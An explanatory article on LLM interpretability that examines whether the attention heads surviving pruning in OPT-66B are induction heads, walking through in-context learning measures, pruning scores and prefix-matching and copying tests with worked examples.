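# Do the attention heads that survive pruning in large language models turn out to be induction heads?

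## Attention heads, in-context learning and the claim of a small core

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to perform a task using examples or other text in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). The ability develops when a large enough network trains on ordinary text, though engineers did not design it in. It drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers have since tried to find out which parts of the network produce it.

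One proposal attributes most of in-context learning to attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to the current one, and in particular to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Pruning research later renewed interest in this idea. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed about 70% of the heads in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, with little loss of accuracy, and found that the important heads overlapped with the induction heads. This might suggest that in-context learning depends on a small core of induction heads, but it doesn't establish it.

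### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, usually with a network called a transformer. The transformer turns each token into a vector (9,216 numbers in OPT-66B) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP), which works on each position separately.

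Both parts add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, and that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

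The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. OPT-66B has 72 in each of its 64 layers, 4,608 in all, and they hold 21.7 billion of its 66 billion parameters. The textbook formula stacks the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as letting each head add its own separate contribution to the stream, so it makes sense to talk about removing a single head.

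A head has two jobs.

- **Where to attend.** From the residual stream at the current position *j* the head computes a query vector *q*, and from every position *i* up to *j* a key vector *k*. The better query and key match, the more weight position *i* gets: *A*(*j*,*i*) = softmax over *i* of (*q*ⱼ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*), where *d* is the length of those vectors. The weights add up to one. "Attention" means these weights and nothing more.
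- **What to write.** The head computes a value vector from each position, averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at position *j*.

An attention head uses one set of weights to select tokens and another to copy them, so it can be good at one and bad at the other. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads clearly copied, meaning that they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to, but they had only a crude way of selecting that token.

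### Two things called in-context learning

The phrase covers two different measurements, and a good deal of the disagreement about induction heads comes from mixing them up.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries a model answers correctly after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt. Bansal and colleagues give a miniature prompt, "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →", which a model answers correctly by continuing with "quack". Researchers call tasks like this abstractive because the answer isn't in the prompt. In extractive tasks, the model only has to pick the answer out of the prompt, such as the first word of a list.

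Token-loss difference is measured on ordinary text, without a task. It is the model's loss at the 50th token of a long text minus its loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In an invented example, a story introduces a "Mrs Okafor", and the surname is token 50. The model had little basis for guessing the name and gave it a probability of 1%, a loss of 4.6. At token 500 the surname follows "Mrs" again, and this time the model gave it 60%, a loss of 0.5. The difference is 4.1 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Few real texts show the effect this clearly, so researchers average the difference over thousands of them.

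Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used this second measure in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), but reversed the subtraction and called it the "in-context learning score". They chose it because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, and acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviors. Yin and Steinhardt named it "token-loss difference" in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) to stop people from treating the two measures as the same quantity.

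The in-context learning score and few-shot performance are different quantities, as the 2022 data hinted. Once past an early stage of training, a two-layer toy model and a 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score, about 0.4 nats. Few-shot performance generally improves with scale, so the score is a poor guide to it.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct demonstration. The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, one of them normally. For the other, they excluded from the training objective every token that a model could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair of tokens (31.7% of the data), so training rewarded copying much less. This model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below the normal model's, and its token-loss difference got worse over training, while the normal model's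 jumped. Yet it averaged 19.5% on 34 abstractive few-shot tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the right answer never appeared among the solved examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model.

Both models perform poorly on these tasks, and the main comparison rests on one training run per condition, though a 2.8-billion-parameter pair showed similar trends. Still, the two measures would be unlikely to diverge like this if they tracked the same ability. Yin and Steinhardt reached the same view by disabling heads in trained models and finding that the heads that mattered most for one measure were not the ones that mattered most for the other.

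### How induction works

Induction is the rule that if token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, B will follow when A appears again, so "A B … A" continues with B. For example, the surname "Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter* splits into "Durs" and "ley". After the name has appeared once, the rule predicts "ley" whenever "Durs" appears again.

A single attention layer cannot do this in general. The head has to attend from the second A to B, but as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A initially share no information. Nothing in the vector for B records that A came before it. So the job takes two heads, in different layers:

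1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at B now holds two facts: this token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, the second A. It computes its keys from the "token before" information, so the key at B matches. The head attends to B.
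3. The same head copies what it finds there. Its output raises the logit of B.

An induction head's keys are shifted by one place, so the head compares the current token with the token before each candidate. Ignoring everything else in the residual stream, the attention score from position *j* to position *i* is *x*ⱼᵀ*W* *x*ᵢ₋₁, where *x* is a token's vector and the matrix *W* gives a high value when two tokens are the same. When the head finds no match, it attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

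Step 2 is prefix matching and step 3 is copying. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as any head that does both on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Random tokens make the test strict because knowing which words tend to follow others doesn't help. The definition is based only on behavior, so a head can qualify even if it uses a different mechanism. GPT-2, for instance, seems to have some induction heads that use the positions of earlier copies of A.

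Real induction heads also don't follow the rule exactly. In a comment published alongside the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with the rule "attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token". This reversed about 65% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. Matching on the last two tokens instead of one reversed another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect on loss unexplained even in this small model.

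### The original hypothesis and its evidence

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found induction heads in very small models with two layers and no feed-forward networks. They identified the mechanism from the weights and checked it on random tokens repeated three times.

In a far more ambitious follow-up a few months later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for the majority of in-context learning in transformers of any size. They included both literal copying and a fuzzy version, in which the head finds something similar to A and predicts something similar to what followed it. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads.

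Much of their argument relies on timing. In every model with more than one layer, token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, and induction heads formed in that same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not show this jump. Because timing alone is weak evidence, the researchers also changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the key at the position before, which meant the model didn't have to learn to shift the keys itself. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

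Then they knocked heads out. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the token-loss difference turned out to depend on induction heads. (Removing most of the *other* heads made the score go up. The likely reason is that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for context to rescue, which is another warning about the measure.)

The evidence for large models was much weaker. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models and only 14 or 15 snapshots of each one's training. It did have some striking examples from a 13-billion-parameter model. One head attended from a sentence in one language to the matching word in another. A second sorted made-up phrases by category, putting about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases of the right type. Both also passed the random-token test, so they were induction heads by the strict definition. These few hand-picked heads are the main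 evidence connecting copying to anything like few-shot learning.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for the majority claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models but only correlational in large ones. The rival explanation they found most compelling was that the jump may mark the point where a model first learns to combine heads across layers, with induction heads being one of several results of that ability.

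### Pruning and ablation

Two kinds of experiment bear on whether the hypothesis carries over to large models. Both switch heads off, but they answer different questions.

Pruning permanently removes heads by setting their outputs to zero, after which their weights can be deleted. Bansal and colleagues gave every head an importance score, an estimate of how strongly a task's loss depends on it. They removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads, tested the model again, removed the next 10%, and so on. If accuracy holds up, the remaining heads are enough for the task, at least together with the feed-forward networks, but the model may not need every one of them.

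Ablation disables chosen heads to learn what they contribute. The experimenter may set a head's output to zero, as in pruning, or to its average over many prompts. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the average because zero can be a value that the rest of the network never received in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual input rather than the missing head. A drop in accuracy shows that the intact model depended on the disabled heads. If accuracy doesn't fall, the heads may still matter, because two heads with similar functions can each make up for the loss of the other.

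### The argument for a small core

Put the pruning result next to the induction-head hypothesis and an argument suggests itself. It has four premises:

1. The heads that survive pruning are unusually rich in induction heads.
2. Removing induction heads damages few-shot performance.
3. The damage comes from the loss of induction itself.
4. A small set of such heads is enough for in-context learning.

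Bansal and colleagues describe a "core nucleus" of important components, but it includes feed-forward networks, and they say that induction heads are not the only heads capable of the more sophisticated behavior. They do not go as far as concluding that in-context learning in large models rests on a core of induction heads that is necessary and sufficient and contains no head that could be removed.

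The first premise is about overlap between two groups of heads, which can occur for reasons unrelated to how the model solves a task. The second premise is causal, and its clearest support comes from tasks that resemble copying, unlike "Ducks → quack". In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences, while zeroing as many randomly chosen other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model's performance fell substantially but stayed above chance.

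Premise 3 sounds like premise 2 but is a separate claim, because ablation removes everything a head does, and the translation head shows that one head can do more than one thing. If some induction heads also help carry a function vector, a compact internal encoding of the task, then removing them could lower few-shot accuracy even if copying played no part. Yin and Steinhardt raise this objection.

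The fourth premise does not follow from the other three, since a set of heads can be necessary but far from sufficient. Pruning does not establish it either, because the 30% of heads left in OPT-66B is nearly 1,400 heads, many of which may not be induction heads. Showing that a small set is enough would require switching off all the other heads and finding that the model still learns from its prompt.

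## Which heads survive pruning

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT, an early language model from Google, with no noticeable loss of quality. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, of another translation model. They removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, but they kept training the encoder while they pruned it.

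These percentages aren't directly comparable because the models and methods differ, and further training can let the remaining heads take over the functions of the removed ones. A surviving head is one that is still present at the highest pruning level that leaves accuracy nearly intact. Which heads survive can therefore depend on the task, the score used to rank the heads, the number of heads removed at a time, whether the researcher ranks or trains again between removals, and how big a drop in accuracy still counts as "nearly intact".

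### Two ways to score a head

Bansal and colleagues measured OPT-66B's accuracy on 14 tasks, each with zero, one and five solved examples in the prompt. Three tasks consist of science questions, and three are tests of common sense, such as Winogrande, in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. The other eight come from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They include COPA, which is about causes and effects, and ReCoRD, which has long reading passages.

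They used two importance scores. The direct one, which they call the oracle score, is the accuracy lost when a component *C* is missing from the model *M*:

IS(*C*) = accuracy(*M*) − accuracy(*M* without *C*)

A negative value means that the model does better without the component. Each component needs its own run through every dataset. That was feasible for the 64 feed-forward networks, but testing 4,608 heads on 14 tasks in three prompt settings would have required 193,536 evaluations of a 66-billion-parameter model.

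For heads they turned to a gradient score, which they took from Michel and colleagues:

IS(*h*) = E | *A*ₕᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*A*ₕ |

Here *A*ₕ is the head's output, *L* is the loss on the tokens of the correct answer, and E is the average over the prompts in a dataset. The formula comes from multiplying the head's output by a factor that is 1 when the head is intact and 0 when it is missing. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, at 1, is *A*ₕᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*A*ₕ. If the loss were linear in the factor, lowering the factor from 1 to 0 would change the loss by the negative of this slope. One forward and one backward pass give the slope for every head at once.

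Here is an invented example with two heads, two prompts and outputs of only two numbers (a real head in OPT-66B has 128).

| | Output | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head P, prompt 1 | (2, 1) | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.5 |
| Head P, prompt 2 | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | +0.5 |
| Head Q, prompt 1 | (5, 0) | (−0.02, 0.4) | −0.1 |
| Head Q, prompt 2 | (5, 0) | (−0.02, 0.4) | −0.1 |

P scores 0.5 and Q scores 0.1, so Q goes first, even though its output is much larger. The loss hardly responds to it.

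Removing Q should raise the loss by about 0.1 on both prompts. Removing P should raise it by 0.5 on one prompt and lower it by 0.5 on the other, for an average change of zero. Pruning by this score still keeps P because the score measures the size of a head's effect on the loss, not whether the head helps. Michel and colleagues took the absolute value because they found this crucial for keeping large positive and negative effects from canceling out.

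So some surviving heads may hurt the model's performance. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that removing certain single heads raised a model's accuracy, while removing one head in the first layer reduced it to nearly zero.

The gradient score is also only an estimate. It uses the slope of the loss with the head at full strength to predict the loss without the head, but the loss may not change linearly in between. The 2019 results are somewhat reassuring, though. Michel and colleagues also pruned their models in order of the measured damage from removing each head alone, and the gradient order was faster to compute and preserved performance better. Accuracy may be too coarse for ranking single heads, because it changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong.

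Another weakness of Bansal and colleagues' ranking is that it uses a mean, so a handful of unusual prompts could move a head up. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by how much the loss rises when that head is masked, and uses the median because masking a head sometimes raises the loss sharply on a few examples. Its rankings were less stable without the median.

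### Removing heads 10% at a time

Bansal and colleagues pruned the model separately for each task and each number of examples, removing about 461 heads at each 10% step. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. On two SuperGLUE tasks, WSC and CB, zero-shot accuracy was higher with about 70% of heads removed than in the full model.

At 70% pruning, about 1,382 heads remain, or between 21 and 22 per layer on average, but the important heads cluster in the intermediate layers. The scoring method may partly explain this pattern. Michel and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer so that no layer could dominate the ranking, but the formula for OPT-66B doesn't include this step.

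This procedure produces 42 rankings, one for each combination of task and prompt setting, and so 42 sets of survivors. To get a common ranking, the researchers averaged each head's score over the 14 tasks, separately for zero, one and five examples. The conference version of the paper gives the average accuracy (in percent) when Bansal and colleagues pruned every task with the common ranking:

| Removed | 0 examples | 1 example | 5 examples |
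|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 50% of heads | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 60% of heads | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| 70% of heads | 53 | 50 | 53 |
| 70% of heads and 20% of feed-forward networks | 52 | 44 | 46 |

With a common ranking, performance starts to fall more steeply between 60% and 70% of heads removed. Someone willing to lose two points would stop at 60% and count 1,843 survivors, while a tolerance of seven points would allow 70% and leave 1,382. The difference is 461 heads, a third of the smaller set.

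A loss of four to seven points is also bigger than it sounds, because most of these tasks let a model choose from a few possible answers, so it can get many right by guessing. When the researchers removed half of the feed-forward networks, average accuracy fell to between 35% and 38%, even with every head in place. If guessing gives about 35%, then removing 70% of the heads eliminates roughly a fifth to a third of OPT-66B's accuracy above guessing.

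A more basic problem is that five solved examples improve the full model's average by only two points over no examples, as the top row of the table shows. The gain falls to one point with 60% of the heads removed and to zero with 70% removed. These are rounded averages, and individual tasks may behave differently. But the pruned model gets most of its accuracy without any solved examples. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about which heads OPT-66B needs to answer questions from a prompt than about which heads it needs to learn from examples.

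Feed-forward networks were harder to remove. Zero-shot accuracy held until about 20% of them were removed, but one-shot and five-shot accuracy held only until about 10% were. Removing a single network could shift accuracy on WSC or on MultiRC, another SuperGLUE task, by up to 20 points in either direction.

Bansal and colleagues then removed heads and feed-forward networks together and looked for the new bend in each setting:

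- With no examples, removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the networks cost 5 points.
- With one example, 70% of the heads and 10% of the networks cost 6 points.
- With five examples, 60% of the heads and 20% of the networks cost 4 points.

When the researchers removed both heads and feed-forward networks, the bends moved by no more than 10 percentage points from where they were when they removed only one kind. This suggests that the two kinds of removal mostly don't interfere, though they do past the bend. With five examples, removing 70% of the heads alone lowers accuracy by 6 points and removing 20% of the networks alone lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by 13. So few-shot accuracy does not stay intact if one removes both the roughly 70% of heads and the roughly 20% of feed-forward networks cited in the paper's abstract.

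### Agreement across tasks and numbers of examples

Bansal and colleagues compared the rankings to see whether different tasks depend on the same heads. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

With five examples, the correlation between two tasks ranged from 0.15 (ReCoRD and WiC, a task about word meanings) to 0.47. ReCoRD was the outlier, with no correlation above 0.31. All the correlations were statistically significant, but with 4,608 heads, any correlation above about 0.04 would be. A correlation around 0.4 means that heads that are important for one task tend to be important for the other, with many exceptions.

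For a single task, the head rankings for different numbers of examples agreed to a similar degree. The average correlation was 0.41 between one and five examples, 0.39 between zero and one, and 0.37 between zero and five. Bansal and colleagues read the slightly higher correlation between one and five examples as a sign that few-shot prompts share a set of heads. But the gap is small. Going from no solved examples to one or five changes the ranking only slightly more than going from one to five.

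As a more practical check, the researchers pruned heads for COPA and Winogrande using ReCoRD's ranking, which had a zero-shot correlation of only 0.13 with either task's own ranking. Zero-shot accuracy barely changed with up to 50% of heads pruned, but fell sharply by the time 70% were pruned. The fall was less steep with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five. In the zero-shot setting, ReCoRD shared 71% of its top 30% of heads with COPA and 76% with Winogrande, compared with 30% expected by chance.

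These overlaps are the best evidence that different tasks rely on many of the same heads, but they fit poorly with the correlation of 0.13. If two tasks share 71% of their top heads, and the order within the top 30% and within the bottom 70% is random, the rank correlation should be about 0.37. A correlation of 0.13 would require the two tasks' rankings to be partly reversed within those groups. That is possible, but the paper doesn't discuss it, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain until someone repeats the measurement.

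In one case, the common ranking also did better than a task's own ranking. At 70%, it gave higher zero-shot accuracy on ReCoRD than the ranking computed from ReCoRD itself. This shouldn't happen if the gradient score finds the best heads for a task. The common ranking may just be less noisy because it averages over 14 tasks.

Two further tasks, MathQA and LAMBADA, were not used to build the common ranking. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, pruning with the common ranking gave accuracy within one or two points of pruning with the task's own ranking. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the common ranking generalizes well to MathQA. But accuracy was only between 20% and 26% to begin with, and guessing among the five options would give 20%, so pruning could hardly lower it. LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, is the only informative test of the two because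 the full model does far better on it, and the common ranking did not transfer as well there.

### How much the survivors depend on the method

Bansal and colleagues scored the heads only once, on the full model. This can be a problem when two heads can each make up for the other's loss, because both can get low scores and be removed in the same batch. If they had scored the heads again after removing the first, the second might have ranked higher.

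A head's importance depends on which other heads are present. In the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied, only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and removing 4 of those improved the translations. Yet quality dropped sharply once the researchers removed much more than 20% of all the model's heads together.

There are more than 10^1200 ways to choose which 1,382 of 4,608 heads to keep, so testing every set to find the best one is impossible. Pruning heads in the order of a fixed list is a shortcut, which computer scientists call a greedy method. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, instead treat pruning as choosing the best subset of a given size. They attach a gate between 0 and 1 to every head and learn the gates' values by gradient descent, with a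 technique that always leaves the requested number of heads. Bansal and colleagues cite this work as showing that the greedy approach is suboptimal and underestimates how much one can prune, and add that they were not trying to find the best pruning.

So the 1,382 surviving heads are only an upper limit on how many heads these tasks need at the given loss of accuracy. A better search might find a smaller set, or a different set of the same size that works equally well.

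A bigger worry is that another score might pick out quite different heads. Recent work on attention sinks gives some idea of how different. Because a head's attention weights always add up to one, the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is a good match. It often goes to the first token of the text, usually a special marker with no meaning of its own, which researchers call an attention sink. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, give each head a sink score, the average share of attention that it puts on the first token:

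sink(*h*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ αₜ,₀

Here *T* is the number of tokens and αₜ,₀ is the weight that the head gives to the first token from position *t*.

Researchers switched off heads one at a time in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Removing heads with high sink scores had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects, and in some cases lowered accuracy. The pattern was clearest in the deeper layers, where high-scoring heads were also most common. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, removing a high-scoring head sometimes lowered accuracy.

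That makes these heads easy candidates for removal. When Sok and colleagues pruned 25% of Llama-3.1-8B by sink score, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Seven of those tasks were also used for OPT-66B. Accuracy fell further with two other criteria. It dropped to 40.3% when they ranked components by the size of their weights, and to 57.2% with a structured version of Wanda, which multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the inputs they receive.

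The three criteria also removed different heads. Sok and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of removed heads by intersection-over-union, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no heads. In their main comparison of three models, the sink score's overlap was between 0.10 and 0.13 with the weight criterion and between 0.22 and 0.45 with the Wanda criterion.

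Pruning 25% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B removes 256 of its 1,024 heads. The sink and weight criteria both removed about 52 of the same heads (an overlap of 0.11), fewer than the 64 expected by chance. The sink and Wanda criteria had about 160 removed heads in common.

These figures describe the removed heads, and with light pruning the figures for the surviving heads can be very different. The sink and weight criteria would still agree on about 73% of the heads they keep, because both keep most of the heads. A similar percentage for OPT-66B is much more informative, because each set there contains only 30% of the heads.

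Sok and colleagues did not test the gradient score, and they recommend their own criterion only for low to moderate pruning, so it is unclear how much the survivors in OPT-66B would change under another method, though they would probably change somewhat. The location of the important heads also varies from study to study. Bansal and colleagues find them in the intermediate layers. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution*, most heads in layers 15 to 27, described as the middle layers, score close to zero. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, argue that heads in the highest layers matter least, because the vectors for different tokens become so similar there that attention does little more than average them. The studies used different models and tests, which may explain part of the variation. Some researchers now combine criteria. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025),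 for example, supplements the gradient score with a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention.

The test used to judge pruning matters as much as the score used to choose which heads to remove. When Sok and colleagues pruned 12.5% of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B by sink score, its multiple-choice average fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model must work through in writing, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. The remaining heads were therefore enough to maintain multiple-choice performance, but the model lost most of its ability to solve these math problems. Most of the 14 tasks used for OPT-66B are multiple-choice.

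An induction head attends to the first token whenever it finds no earlier match, so on text with little repetition it can look just like an attention sink. Sok and colleagues computed their sink scores from MMLU questions without solved examples, which may contain few repeats to match. Pruning by those scores could discard an induction head that a gradient score computed on few-shot prompts would keep.

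## How prefix matching and copying are scored

Induction heads' behavior is visible only in text with repeats, so researchers repeat a sequence of random tokens several times and record where each head attends. Bansal and colleagues tested all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B for prefix matching this way, and used a separate test for copying. They adapted both tests from Olsson and colleagues.

### Prefix matching

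The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. For OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Rank the model's vocabulary by frequency and discard the 4% most common and the 4% least common tokens.
2. Draw *L* different tokens at random and repeat the block four times, which gives a text of 4*L* tokens.
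3. Run the model on this text and record each head's attention weights.
4. At every position in the second, third and fourth copies, find all earlier occurrences of the current token and add up the head's attention to the tokens right after them.
5. Add up the results for all of these positions and divide by 3*L*, the number of positions.

In symbols, where *A*(*j*,*i*) is the attention from position *j* to position *i* and *x* is the token at a position:

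PM(*h*) = (1/3*L*) Σⱼ Σᵢ *A*(*j*, *i*+1), for *j* from *L*+1 to 4*L* and every *i* < *j* with *x*ᵢ = *x*ⱼ

The researchers did this for 100 random blocks, one of each odd length from 25 to 223, and averaged the results. The score runs from 0 to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would score about 0.01.

In an invented example, two heads process the block "lamp river seven" repeated four times. When the current token is "river", the prefix matching score counts attention to every earlier "seven".

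| Current token | Head R | Head S |
|---|---|---|
| "river" in copy 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| "river" in copy 3 | 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 | 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 |
| "river" in copy 4 | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 |

If the sums for "lamp" and "seven" are the same, R scores 0.75 and S scores 0.05.

Papers tend to describe the score as the average of all the relevant attention weights, which obscures the addition within each row. A literal average could never exceed 0.5. Each token of the block has one earlier successor in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth. That makes six weights, and a head has at most 3 units of attention to divide among them, one per copy. Published scores go well above 0.5, so researchers must be adding the weights at each position, as the pseudo-code for OPT-66B does.

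Olsson and colleagues used 10 blocks of exactly 25 tokens. Bansal and colleagues varied the block length because OPT-66B can read much longer texts, but this also makes the test stricter. When every block has 25 tokens, the right place to attend in the most recent earlier copy is always 24 tokens back, so a head that always attended 24 tokens back would get a perfect score without matching anything. With the lengths used for OPT-66B, the same head would succeed on only one block in 100.

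### Copying

The copying score measures how far a head raises the prediction of the token it attends to most, relative to the other tokens it could attend to. The steps are:

1. Draw a sequence of between 100 and 892 different random tokens, this time without repeating it.
2. At each position, take the head's output on its own and convert it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with the residual stream after its last layer.
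3. Keep only the probabilities of the tokens that the head could attend to from that position. Subtract their mean and set negative results to zero.
4. Divide the result for the token the head attends to most by the sum of the results for all the tokens.

If *p*ₖ is the probability of attendable token *k*, *p̄* is the mean of these probabilities and *m* is the most-attended token, the score at one position is

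*r*ₘ / Σₖ *r*ₖ, where *r*ₖ = max(0, *p*ₖ − *p̄*)

Bansal and colleagues averaged this over all positions and 100 sequences. Now suppose that both invented heads read "lamp river seven cloud" and attend mostly to "river":

| | lamp | river | seven | cloud | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head R, probability | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | |
| Head R, above the mean | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | | 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25 |
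| Head S, probability | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | |
| Head S, above the mean | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | | 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90 |

R reliably attends to the right position, but it mostly raises the logit of a different token from the one there. S copies whatever it attends to, but its attention doesn't follow prefix matches. Neither is an induction head by Olsson and colleagues' definition.

The copying score is a share, so it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. If all of S's differences from the mean were a thousand times smaller, its score would still be 0.90, even though S would hardly affect the model's predictions.

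The text for the copying test also contains no repeats, so an induction head has nothing to match. Bansal and colleagues intended to measure prefix matching and copying independently, though they acknowledge that the two are intertwined in practice. A head can therefore score high on both tests without anyone having observed it find a match and copy what followed.

Copying scores from different papers may also be on different scales. Olsson and colleagues rescaled theirs to run from −1 to 1, but Bansal and colleagues did not. A score of 0.20 is 60% of the way up the rescaled range, but it would be near the bottom in OPT-66B, the model Bansal and colleagues studied.

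### Shorter tests and the spread of scores

Later studies mostly use a shorter version of the prefix-matching test. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) repeated blocks of 50 random tokens four times and averaged the scores over five blocks. They tested the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2-20B and Meta's Llama-3-8B.

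In Llama-3-8B, about 31 of the 1,024 heads (3%) scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest score was 0.98. These heads put anywhere from about a third to nearly all of their attention on the tokens that induction requires.

The scores have no natural cutoff in this range. Olsson and colleagues also describe them as a continuum, though with a clear group of heads far above chance. Researchers therefore usually count a fixed share of heads from the top of the ranking, such as 1% or 3%, as induction heads, so the number of induction heads in a model depends partly on the share they choose.

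Another common version repeats the text only twice. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, used *N* = 1,000 common tokens followed by the same 1,000 tokens, and computed

*I* = (1/(*N*−1)) Σᵢ *A*(*i*, *i*−*N*+1), for *i* from *N*+1 to 2*N*−1

Every token in the second copy has exactly one earlier occurrence, so there is no need to sum attention over several occurrences. The right token is always 999 places back, farther than in any of the texts used for OPT-66B, where the longest distance is 668. A head that matches well only over short distances could do well on the four-repeat test and badly on this one. The four-repeat test also gives a head up to three correct places to attend, which may make high scores easier. Because the length is fixed here, a head could again score well by attending a fixed distance back without matching tokens, although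 a head that always attends exactly 999 tokens back seems unlikely.

The published results of the two versions are hard to reconcile. Bajaj and colleagues report mean scores between 0.26 and 0.54 for eight models from four families, and say that most heads within a model have similar scores. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean is 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If that is the standard deviation across heads, most heads in Llama-3.1-8B score above 0.3, compared with about 3% in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model with the same number of heads.

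The number of repeats can't plausibly explain such a gap. It would also be odd for nearly every head to do prefix matching, since heads in the first layer have no information about which token came before the one they attend to. The average scores that Bajaj and colleagues report therefore need an independent check, even if their ranking of the heads is right.

### Heads that don't fit the definition

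Copying without prefix matching is common. Olsson and colleagues note that transformers contain many copying heads, only some of which are induction heads. In OPT-66B, even heads that are unimportant for the 14 tasks can copy to some degree.

Prefix matching without much direct copying also occurs in real models. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found in their 13-billion-parameter model has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20 on their stretched scale. A head in the same model that copies text literally scores 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. The translation head often attends to the right foreign word without directly raising the probability of its translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the head's output first. The copying score leaves out any such processing because it is calculated by converting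 the head's output straight into predictions, as if no layers came after it.

Other heads depend on meaning. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the model's score for a related word that has already appeared in the text. When such a head attends to "pen", for example, it raises the score for "writing", because a pen is used for writing. They studied the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B, using paragraphs in which relations between entities were labeled.

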